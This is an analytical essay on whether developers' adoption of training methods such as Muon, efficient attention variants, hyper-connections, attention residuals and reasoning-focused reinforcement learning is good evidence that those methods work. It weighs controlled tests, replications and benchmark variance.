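The evidence that developers keep using Muon is encouraging, though it comes from only two companies. Moonshot apparently still used Muon in K3, a year after K2, by which time it had plenty of experience with the method's problems. DeepSeek kept it in V4.1-Flash, but this is weaker evidence because that report came only three months after the V4 report.

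Software support has also grown. PyTorch, a very widely used package for building neural networks, now includes Muon, the optimizer that Jordan and colleagues designed. It scales Muon's updates the inventors' way by default, but programmers can choose Moonshot's way instead. PyTorch has no default optimizer, so programmers who want Muon still have to select it.

Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, while Wen and colleagues measured only about a 1.1-fold speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters. Either gain could justify switching if changing the software takes little enough work. Muon's adoption suggests that several developers found the gain worth having, but we can't infer from it which estimate is more accurate.

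### Muon outside pretraining

The record is also narrow. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) points out that work on Muon has been almost entirely about pretraining, whereas far more people fine-tune models (train a finished model further for their own purposes). Most of them start from a model that someone else trained with Adam or AdamW. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model with Muon gave worse results than staying with Adam, and fine-tuning a Muon-pretrained model with Adam also hurt results. The paper's explanation is that changing optimizers disrupts what the model learned in pretraining.

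The damage largely disappeared with LoRA, a popular technique that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Muon then did about as well as Adam on language and vision tasks. That removes an obstacle to using Muon, but similar performance gives developers little reason to switch.

Muon's results in reinforcement learning depend on details that a list of adopters would not include. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared it with AdamW for training models to carry out tasks over many steps. With one way of scaling its updates, Muon stayed stable at large step sizes where AdamW became unreliable, and the model succeeded more often late in training. Tuning AdamW narrowed the gap. Scaling Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's removed the gain, and Moonshot and DeepSeek base their scaling in pretraining on this kind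 of matching.

Li and colleagues found that Muon's results on image classifiers were mixed as well. So of the four kinds of use, only pretraining has several large adopters. There is good evidence that Muon has lasted as a way to pretrain language models, but the evidence that it will replace AdamW generally is much weaker.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

A developer can adopt a method in a large model and then drop it, as happened with linear attention. In standard (full) attention, a model compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. Hybrid models use linear attention in some layers and full attention in the rest.

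MiniMax built hybrids of this kind for MiniMax-Text-01 and MiniMax-M1, using a form called Lightning Attention. Its next model, M2, went back to full attention. Raschka notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that all 62 layers use full attention and that MiniMax had also tested a hybrid with sliding windows, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens.

Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, a post that MiniMax (2025) also published under the company's name. According to Sun, the early hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks in common use at the time, and MiniMax's own small models gave the same result. At a larger scale, the hybrid showed clear weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information.

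MiniMax then devised tests that tracked this weakness with less computation, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model. "We haven't run those experiments yet," Sun wrote. Harder tasks take more computation to give a statistically clear answer, and MiniMax was interested in more efficient attention because computation is limited.

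The rest of the explanation concerns engineering. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention once a text passes a few thousand tokens. To get that saving in a working product, MiniMax would have had to solve several problems:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so storing its running summary in a compact, low-precision format is risky.
- A service needs to reuse earlier work when many requests begin with the same text.
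- The method has to work with speculative decoding, in which a system drafts several tokens cheaply and the main model then checks them.

Sun thought all three were solvable. He also warned that an experiment on last month's training data might give the opposite result on this month's.

This account weakens the main argument for trusting adoption. MiniMax had tested the method privately and had a lot of money at stake, but its early tests, like public ones, used small models and benchmarks that missed the problem. Its later decision to drop the method doesn't settle whether the method is good either, because that decision reflected a weakness MiniMax may have fixed, an experiment it hadn't run, and software that wasn't ready.

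Many readers took it as a verdict anyway. Scholak wrote that within days "the internet was convinced" that efficient attention was dead, and objected that MiniMax had not said so. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* later called the company's results "definitive". Sun's post uses much weaker language and opens its conclusions with "We are always working on it."

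By June 2026 MiniMax had changed its attention method again. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-wrote, describes the method behind the company's next model, M3. A small search component divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens, scores each block for relevance, and selects 16 of them. The main part of the attention layer then runs ordinary softmax attention on those blocks, so it processes at most 2,048 tokens however long the text is.

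At a length of a million tokens, this cut the computation for attention by a factor of 28.4. Most of the remaining computation is in the search, which still has to score the whole text. That computation therefore still grows quadratically with the text's length, though from a much lower starting point, so M3 loses the main theoretical advantage of linear attention.

Lai and colleagues compared the method with full attention in a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and found similar benchmark results. Most academic groups can't afford a comparison nearly that large. But the earlier hybrid had also matched full attention on the benchmarks of its time, so this result needs the same caution.

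Other developers have made different choices. DeepSeek-V4 compresses groups of tokens into single entries and, in some layers, attends to only a selection of those entries. Lai and colleagues list a 2026 Qwen model among the hybrids, which replace some full-attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. Moonshot released Kimi Linear, a model with linear attention, at about the time MiniMax was explaining why it had stopped using linear attention.

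Whether the method lasted depends on how narrowly one defines it. MiniMax did not retain linear attention, although other developers continued to work on it. Within about eight months, MiniMax's products were again using some form of attention that needs less compute.

### Methods that nobody discloses

Companies that keep their models closed seldom publish their training recipes, so an adoption count can leave out some of the most capable models. The developers in Muon's record all publish technical reports, as do those that Wen and colleagues named as not having switched. The comparison between the two groups is therefore fair, but it doesn't show what the closed companies do.

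Some methods are easier to detect than others. When a developer releases a model openly, outsiders can see which kind of attention it uses, because they need that information to run it, but they can't easily tell which optimizer trained it. Counts of attention designs can therefore include every openly released model, while counts of optimizers depend on what developers choose to report.

Failures are harder still to count. If ten companies try a method and three keep it, the public record may show three adopters and no rejections, since companies have little reason to announce that they gave up on a method. MiniMax explained itself only because it had already released hybrid models and people kept asking what had happened.

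A partial answer is to count undisclosed models as unknown and report a range, as in the example of the 20 models. The range will often be wide, but it avoids assuming that a company that doesn't disclose its methods isn't using a particular one, or that closed companies do whatever open ones do.

### Ten adopters or one decision

Adopters also influence one another. When DeepSeek adopted Muon, it followed Moonshot in adding weight decay and scaling the updates so that it could reuse its AdamW settings. If DeepSeek switched mainly because Moonshot had done well with Muon, the two adoptions provide less evidence than two independent decisions would.

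A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation between adopters can weaken the evidence from adoption. Suppose each of n adopters gives a noisy signal of whether a method is good, and any two signals have a correlation of ρ. Together they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent signals. With ten adopters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. More adopters would add little, because the total stays below 2 at this correlation.

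Nobody knows the real correlation for Muon, but an outsider can look for signs that a developer did its own work, and DeepSeek's reports contain several. DeepSeek extended the orthogonalisation from five steps to ten and changed the formula for the last two. Under the new formula, a pattern with a strength of 0.70 goes to 0.97 and then almost exactly to 1, whereas the original steps leave it fluctuating. DeepSeek also left out a safeguard that Moonshot had used to stop attention scores from growing too large, because DeepSeek's network already normalised the relevant values.

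These changes show that DeepSeek studied Muon closely, but they don't show that it compared Muon carefully with AdamW. Neither does the published result for head-wise Muon, which compares two versions of Muon. The V4.1-Flash report describes one comparison with Adam. Adam would have taken up too much memory for a new component called Engram, so DeepSeek used an optimizer that follows Muon's general procedure with a different balancing step. DeepSeek reports that this optimizer performed better than Adam as well as saving memory.

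A company may first try a method because a rival uses it, but by the time it plans its next model, it has its own results to judge by. Moonshot's continued use of Muon in K3 is therefore better evidence of a lasting shift than another company's first trial would be, even though only the new company would add to a simple count of adopters.

### Hardware and the cost of switching

A method can also spread because it suits the machines and software that developers already have. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, called this the "hardware lottery", since an equally good idea may lose simply because current chips run it badly. Muon has benefited somewhat from this, because its extra computation consists of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly.

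Even so, Muon did not fit existing systems perfectly. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimizer, estimated Muon's overhead for a training run like that of Llama 3, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Muon's inventors had calculated only 0.5%. They had assumed that no two chips would repeat the same calculation, but the software available in early 2025 made many of them do so. Spreading the work more efficiently was possible in theory, but the chips would have had to exchange much more data.

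Engineers have since reduced the problem. NVIDIA added Muon to Megatron, its software for training very large models, and tested it by training Kimi K2's design on 256 of its chips. It found that training was only very slightly slower than with AdamW. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in showing that they run popular methods well. Still, the result suggests that the earlier obstacle was partly a lack of software, and that one prominent adopter can lead others to write it.

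M3 is a clearer example of hardware and software influencing a design choice. Lai and colleagues say they kept softmax attention to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. They chose the block size partly to suit the chips, and they can convert a model already trained with full attention with little loss of quality. Switching to linear attention required developers to give up more of what they already had.

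Someone who judges by adoption can reply that running well on real machines is part of what makes a method good. That is correct for a developer training a model this year, but a forecaster has to ask whether the advantage would last if chips or how people use models changed. Sun expected forms of attention that need less compute to become more attractive as texts grow longer and chips improve more slowly, so M2's design is better evidence about conditions in 2025 than about the long run.

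Fine-tuning similarly ties developers to older methods. Most existing models were trained with Adam or AdamW, so people who fine-tune them have a reason to keep using those optimizers even if Muon would have been better from the start. The same effect could later favour Muon, because people who build on a Kimi or DeepSeek model will be starting from one trained with Muon.

### Counting papers instead of models

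Conference papers are public, so counting them avoids the problem of secrecy and provides a clear denominator. Cristianini made an early attempt to study a shift in AI this way in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a journal track marking the 2012 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He examined the contents of the field's longest-running conference series to understand the rise of data-driven machine learning.

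Cristianini took his concepts from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science who popularised the term "paradigm shift". In his account, a shift happens when a community replaces one set of assumptions and values with another. Researchers often absorb the new set from success stories, which show which questions to ask and what a good answer looks like. AlexNet became such a story for computer vision. Muon hasn't changed the field in this sense, because a developer can replace AdamW with it and still judge the finished model the same way.

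Papers can therefore reveal a change in goals that a list of training recipes would miss. But they show what researchers write about, which may differ from what developers use. AdamW could remain the standard optimizer for years with hardly any papers about it, because there is little new to say. Muon attracts many papers partly because much about it can still be improved. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) cites at least five proposed Muon variants, including AdaMuon, NorMuon and Mousse, but their publication doesn't show that any developer has trained a large model with them.

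Another problem with citation counts is that they rise even when the citing paper argues against the method. Wen and colleagues' study did not confirm the speed-up claimed for Sophia, but it still added one to Sophia's citation count.

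## When a controlled test rejects a method that a developer adopts: hyper-connections

Hyper-connections change how information passes from one Transformer layer to the next. In a controlled test by Zhao and colleagues at Tencent, adding them lowered the average score by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters, and training broke down at 3 billion. DeepSeek still used a version of them in DeepSeek-V4, a far larger model. Whether DeepSeek's choice conflicts with the test depends on what each team built.

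### From one stream to four

An ordinary Transformer's residual connections carry a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Researchers call this list the residual stream, x, and each attention or feed-forward step F adds its output to it:

x ← x + F(x)

After any number of steps, the result is the original x plus everything the steps have added. During training, corrections travel back to the early layers along the same direct route, which helps keep very deep networks stable.

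Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, carry several streams side by side, typically four. Each step then has four parts:

1. Read: combine the four streams into one input of the normal size, using learned weights.
2. Compute: run the attention or feed-forward step on that input.
3. Mix: multiply the four streams by a learned 4×4 matrix, so that each new stream is a combination of the old ones.
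4. Write: add the step's output to each stream, with a learned weight for each.

In symbols, this is X ← MX + wF(rX), where X holds the four streams, M is the mixing matrix, and r and w are the reading and writing weights.

The network can carry more information forward with hardly any extra arithmetic, because F still works on an input of the normal size. Raschka notes that in a 7-billion-parameter model from the original paper, the number of operations per token rose only from 13.36 to 13.38 billion. But the computer also has to store and move the wider stream, so the added time can be much larger than the operation count suggests.

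Most of the benefit seems to come from the mixing. In *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) switched on the learned parts one at a time. The mixing matrix alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding the learned reading and writing weights brought the total reduction to only 0.027.

### How repeated mixing can amplify a signal

The mixing matrix is also the risky part, because its effects multiply. If each matrix makes a signal 10% stronger, 60 of them make it about 300 times as strong (1.1⁶⁰). If each makes it 10% weaker, less than 1/500 of it remains. An ordinary residual connection avoids both problems because it passes the old stream on unchanged.

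DeepSeek ran into this in a model with 27 billion parameters. The model has 30 layers with two steps each, and therefore 60 mixing matrices. Xie and colleagues found that the combined mixing could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000. Growth of 14% at each of the 60 steps would be enough to produce that. Around training step 12,000, the loss jumped and the gradients became unstable.

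Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), is to make every mixing matrix doubly stochastic. This means that no entry is negative and that every row and every column adds up to 1. The model first produces an unrestricted matrix, and an exponential function makes all its entries positive. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm then divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats. Here is what it does to a small matrix:

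| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 round | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.661 | 0.339 | 0.328 | 0.672 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.666 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The entries are approaching 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 4. The finished matrix turns them into 8 and 6. The total is still 14, and neither value can exceed the old maximum, because each is a weighted average of the old ones. Multiplying two doubly stochastic matrices gives another doubly stochastic matrix, so the same limit applies after 60 steps as after one. The product has a spectral norm of at most 1, so it can't lengthen any vector.

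This guarantee covers only the mixing. The layers still add their own outputs, which can become too large for other reasons. Averaging also makes the streams more alike. Applying the same matrix again turns 8 and 6 into about 7.3 and 6.7, and if this continued, separate streams would be of little use. A model can avoid that by learning matrices that mix the streams only slightly.

DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, so the result is approximate. Each round adjusts the rows last, which leaves a small error in the columns, and the columns govern the corrections that travel backwards. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest combined gain was about 1.6 instead of 3,000. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) proposes removing the remaining error by building the matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. The matrix is then doubly stochastic from the start.

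### What the two teams tested

| | Tencent | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | Two | Four |
| Learned mixing matrix | No | Yes, with and without the constraint |
| Parameters | 1.2 and 3 billion | 3, 9 and 27 billion |
| Parameters used per token | All | 0.6, 1.7 and 4.1 billion |
| Training tokens | About 23 billion | 39, 105 and 262 billion |
| Result | −2.0 points at 1.2 billion; training failed at 3 billion | +3.6 points unconstrained and +4.5 constrained, at 27 billion |

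DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table's point gains are averages over the eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues report. Both versions beat the ordinary design on all eight, and the constrained version beat the unconstrained one on seven.

DeepSeek's paper reports no repeated runs, and its figures have no error bars. The constrained version ended with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary design's. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same baseline on two brands of chip, the losses differed by 0.015, so a gap of 0.021 in one pair of runs would not be convincing by itself. The benchmark gains are more persuasive, since several are around 7 points. But all eight benchmark results come from the same two training runs, so chance variation in those runs could affect them all.

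Zhao and colleagues also write that DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, used hyper-connections, and that the inventors got their positive result on a model of that size. Both statements appear to be mistaken. *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's report, lists the constrained version among the changes from V3 and says that it strengthens the conventional residual connections. Raschka writes that the inventors used a 7-billion-parameter model that was not a mixture of experts. The record of adoption therefore starts with V4 and includes only the constrained version.

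### Which differences could explain the conflict

The Tencent version left out most of the method, including the mixing matrix and the learned reading from several streams. It has an ordinary residual stream and a second stream that holds a moving average of the layers' outputs. At the start of training, the average moves about a tenth of the way towards each new output and contributes nothing to the result, so the network begins as an ordinary Transformer. In DeepSeek's ablation, the mixing matrix alone accounted for about four fifths of the improvement in loss, so a bad score without it is weak evidence against the full method.

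The failure at 3 billion parameters is also not evidence about whether DeepSeek's constraint works, because the constraint acts on a matrix that the Tencent network didn't contain. Gradients in that run grew from about step 15,000, and training collapsed at step 18,300. DeepSeek had similar-looking trouble with unconstrained hyper-connections, but the cause must have been different, since the Tencent version had no mixing matrices to multiply together. Zhao and colleagues blame drift in the moving average.

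The constraint in the version DeepSeek adopted could explain only part of the conflict. DeepSeek's unconstrained version had already gained 3.6 points at 27 billion parameters despite its instability, and the constraint added only 0.9. The lack of a constraint could explain a collapse in a full version of the original method, but it doesn't explain a loss of 2 points in a smaller model that finished training.

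Scale is a weaker explanation for the conflicting results than the parameter counts suggest. Zhao and colleagues accept that some of the methods they rejected might help in models larger than theirs. But DeepSeek's smallest comparison took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per model, slightly less than a Tencent run at 1.2 billion parameters. These estimates use the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek reports that its constrained version was already ahead in that smallest comparison, and that the lead shrank slightly as the models grew. If so, the method should have helped with the amount of compute Tencent used. The benefit might still depend on the mixture-of-experts design, which Tencent didn't test.

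Tuning is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's gain. The Tencent team used one learning rate for every method, and DeepSeek's appendix lists one learning rate for each model size, apparently shared by all three designs. DeepSeek's settings may still have happened to suit hyper-connections.

The choice of benchmarks probably matters a little. DeepSeek's largest gains came on tests that need several steps of reasoning, such as GSM8K (7.1 points) and BBH (7.2). Its scores rose by only 1 and 2 points on HellaSwag and PIQA, two common-sense tests that both teams used. Both teams also used the general-knowledge test MMLU, but Tencent's baseline scored 27% on it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers, so a model that small could hardly have shown an improvement. This might hide a gain, but it wouldn't make a gain look like a loss.

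The missing mixing matrix is therefore the most likely reason for the disagreement. The Tencent result gives developers good reason to avoid that two-stream version, but little reason to avoid DeepSeek's.

### What adoption adds

As with Muon, DeepSeek-V4 shows that the constrained version can work in a very large model, but not that it made the model better. The larger V4 model has 61 layers and uses the same four streams and 20 rounds as the earlier experiments, but DeepSeek changed the attention and the optimizer at the same time. The section of the V4 report that describes the method doesn't compare it with ordinary residual connections.

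DeepSeek also saw repeated spikes in the loss while training V4. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers and suppressed them with two other techniques. The spikes show that controlling the mixing didn't make the whole model stable, but they aren't evidence against hyper-connections.

According to the report, DeepSeek kept many "preliminarily validated components and tricks" in V4 to reduce risk, and it now considers the architecture relatively complex. It plans to reduce the design to its essentials, so a later model could drop hyper-connections even if no one finds a fault in them.

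So far DeepSeek has kept hyper-connections. According to Raschka, V4.1-Flash also uses four streams but calculates each step's reading weights during the previous step. This lets the software update the streams in one pass through memory instead of several. DeepSeek would have less reason to do this work if it expected to drop the method soon.

Even in DeepSeek's optimised software, the constrained version made training take 6.7% longer. A fair comparison would give the ordinary model that extra time too. Suppose the reducible loss is 1 and falls with computation raised to the power 0.05, as in the earlier example. Training the ordinary model 6.7% longer would then lower its loss by about 0.003, or by about 0.01 if the exponent were 0.15. DeepSeek's reported improvement of 0.021 is larger than either, so the method looks worth the extra time if the improvement is real. It would slow training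 more for developers with less efficient software.

### Attention residuals

Moonshot has replaced the same part of the Transformer in a different way, with attention residuals. Each step calculates a relevance score for each earlier output, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average as its input instead of the sum of everything that earlier steps added. A late layer can therefore put most of the weight on one early layer's output.

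*Depth Memory* (2026), which builds on the method, makes the weight of each earlier output vᵢ proportional to exp(q · norm(vᵢ)), where q is a list of numbers that each layer learns and norm puts every output on the same scale. The full version must keep all the earlier outputs in memory. A block version uses less memory by grouping the layers and keeping one sum for each completed group.

Zhao and colleagues tested the full version, which lost more than 6 points at both model sizes. But their formula divides each score by the square root of the stream's width, which the one in *Depth Memory* does not do. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) also gives the original formula without that division.

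At 1.2 billion parameters, the divisor is about 45. An output whose score is 3 higher than another's would normally get e³, or about 20, times the weight. After the division, it gets only 1.07 times the weight, so the layer's input is close to a plain average of the outputs. A network can compensate by learning larger values of q. Nobody has measured how much of the loss comes from the divisor, and that would be the first thing to check in a repeat of the test.

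Raschka's *Attention Residuals* describes Moonshot's own comparison. The company trained two models of the same design from scratch, one with ordinary residual connections and one with the block version. Each trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 60 times as many as in the Tencent test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Moonshot reported a benefit in a large mixture-of-experts model.

Moonshot then adopted the method. Kimi (2026) names attention residuals as one of the two main architectural changes in Kimi K3, along with a form of linear attention. K3 is therefore a second very large model whose developer gave up ordinary residual connections in 2026. As with V4, how much the method itself contributed is unknown. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Moonshot claimed its training was about 2.5 times as efficient as before, but credited the gain to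 the combination of both architectural changes, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes.

The two adoptions suggest that ordinary residual connections leave room for improvement in very large models. They don't show which replacement is better, since the companies chose different ones.

### Whether anyone has replicated either method

Other researchers built on both methods within months. *oHC* (2026) replaces the doubly stochastic matrices with orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of a signal exactly. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) lets each layer make several selections from the earlier outputs at once, and *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) combines Moonshot's method with hyper-connections.

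This work shows that outsiders can implement the methods, but its aim isn't replication. Someone who proposes a variant of DeepSeek's method wants to beat that method, and has less reason to check carefully whether the variant beats an ordinary Transformer. For example, *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) reports that an exact way of enforcing the constraint did better than DeepSeek's 20 rounds in a small image model. That comparison leaves open whether the constrained design is worth using.

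Researchers are starting to treat the original claim as settled. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which studies what the separate streams do, says in its background section that using several streams "has been shown" to improve both stability and benchmark scores. The International Conference on Machine Learning also accepted *mHC* for 2026, but peer reviewers don't normally retrain a model with 27 billion parameters. As of autumn 2026, no outside team seems to have published a repeat of DeepSeek's main comparison or of Moonshot's.

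### An experiment that would settle it

An independent team could start at 1.2 billion parameters and compare four designs in the same software: ordinary residual connections, full hyper-connections without the constraint, the constrained version, and Tencent's two-stream version. Each design would get five trial runs to find a good learning rate, then three runs with different seeds. At Tencent's 16 hours per run, the 32 runs would take about three weeks, or somewhat longer if the wider streams slowed training. If scores varied as much as Tencent's baseline did, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.17 points, so a gain of 1 point would be easy to see. Testing attention residuals with and without the divisor would add 16 runs.

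If the full versions beat the ordinary design and the two-stream version loses again, the missing mixing matrix explains the conflict. If every version loses, the team would need to repeat the comparison on a mixture of experts like DeepSeek's, with about 4 billion parameters active per token. Each run would take roughly 20 to 40 times as much computation as a small one, so the team would need to test only the ordinary and constrained designs. A gain there would mean the method depends on scale or on the type of network. If there were still no gain, DeepSeek's improvement would probably have come from its own software, data or luck, and V4's success would have to be due to its other changes.

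## When a family of methods lasts but many of its results do not: reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers have adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning far more widely than hyper-connections or Muon, yet many published results about it have not held up. These results involve three separate claims. The first, about the family of methods, is that a model reasons better after training that rewards answers for passing an automatic check. The second, about a variant, is that a particular algorithm, data set and group of settings does this better than its rivals. The third is about why the training works, for instance whether it teaches new skills or brings out ones the model already had. A claim about a variant or an explanation can be wrong without much weakening the claim about the family.

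### From o1 to an open recipe

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that scores rose with more training and with more time to work on each problem. It did not publish the algorithm, the data or the amount of computation, so outsiders who tested the model could not replicate the method.

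Much of the method behind DeepSeek's R1 was public before the model was. In February 2024, DeepSeek researchers had described Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most open projects now use. In November, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek combined these elements in R1, which it released in January 2025 with the model's weights and a paper describing the training. In R1-Zero, an experimental version, reinforcement learning alone raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%.

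DeepSeek kept its training data and code private, so other groups had to rebuild the method. Within a week, a group at Berkeley had taught a small model an arithmetic game this way, and a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had improved a 7-billion-parameter model with about 8,000 mathematics problems. These independent implementations replicated the basic effect, but on models about a hundredth of R1's size or smaller.

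Large developers moved quickly too:

| Developer | First public reasoning model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |
| Mistral | Magistral | June 2025 |

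Six developers had a reasoning model within about five months of o1-preview. By comparison, a year passed between Moonshot's first large model trained with Muon and the next developer's. The six developers did not decide independently, since they had all seen o1's scores, and the closed companies have published few details of their training. But the speed suggests that the basic method does not depend much on one company's software or data.

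### How the training works

The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes a group of attempts, say eight. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages, which say how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely.

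| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the group gives no information about which to prefer. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups, and a model that never solves it will never get a useful reward from it. The reward also applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't identify which step was good.

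### What happened when others re-tested the variants

After R1, many small groups announced improved training recipes. They often started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason by imitating R1's written solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose work showed how much scores on these tests vary with random seeds and hardware, tested nine published variants with one standard procedure. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs for the two AIME tests and three runs for MATH-500.

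| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| L1-Exact | 24.4% | 22.3% | 86.6% |
| L1-Max | 27.7% | 21.0% | 84.7% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
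| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but the re-test found no significant improvement. The two L1 models are a special case because they were trained mainly to give shorter answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR was robustly better than the starting model.

They also wrote that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall entirely within the starting model's range of scores. That comparison is right for a single run but too strict for an average of ten. DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2024 is 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, and FastCuRL's is 7.6 with a standard error of 2.0. Both leads remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine variants. On AIME 2025, only DeepScaleR's does. Most of the other variants showed little or no improvement.

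The seeds in this experiment changed only the sampling of answers. Nobody retrained the variants, so the table shows whether the released models are better, but a second training run with the same recipe might turn out differently. The starting model also matters because it had already been trained to imitate the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning, so these experiments measured what further reinforcement learning adds.

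Results were better with models that had not yet had such training. Three groups had applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model pretrained on a lot of mathematics. In the re-test, their models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, up from 64.3% for the starting model. None of the three clearly improved on AIME 2025. Alibaba's fine-tuned version, which the re-test used as a stronger baseline, scored 82.9% on MATH-500.

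Open Reasoner Zero, another group's model, beat the equivalent Alibaba baseline on five of six tests, for example by 83.9% to 77.1% on MATH-500. The paper says the model won on all six, but its results table shows the model behind on the Minerva test (31.6% against 34.9%).

Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions did better still. OpenThinker, which learned from R1's solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the Alibaba baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning is the more mature method. It probably is for someone with a small model and access to a good teacher model. But R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so OpenThinker's success also depends on reinforcement learning.

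### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the correct-answer reward with worse and worse substitutes. After 300 steps, they measured the gain on MATH-500 from the model's starting score of 49.4%.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
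| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, but they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. So anyone who tested a new reward only on this model could have reported success even if the reward was uninformative. Many people were testing only on Qwen models, because these were the usual choice for open research. Shao and colleagues re-tested two published methods that use little or no labelled data, and found that both worked on Qwen but often failed on other models.

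The other model families gave a different result. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute, hardly changed under false rewards and improved significantly only with correct ones. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under false rewards. The effect was also much weaker on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data. The substitute rewards changed Qwen's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, while correct rewards had a clear advantage.

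Part of the effect comes from a weak baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same starting model at 64.3% on MATH-500, using settings chosen to suit it. That is 15 points above Shao and colleagues' starting point. Adding Shao and colleagues' gains to their starting point gives final scores of 70.8% for random rewards and 78.5% for correct ones. Measured from 64.3%, the gains would be 6.5 and 14.2 points. The two teams used different software, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from the model learning to answer in a form that better settings would have produced anyway.

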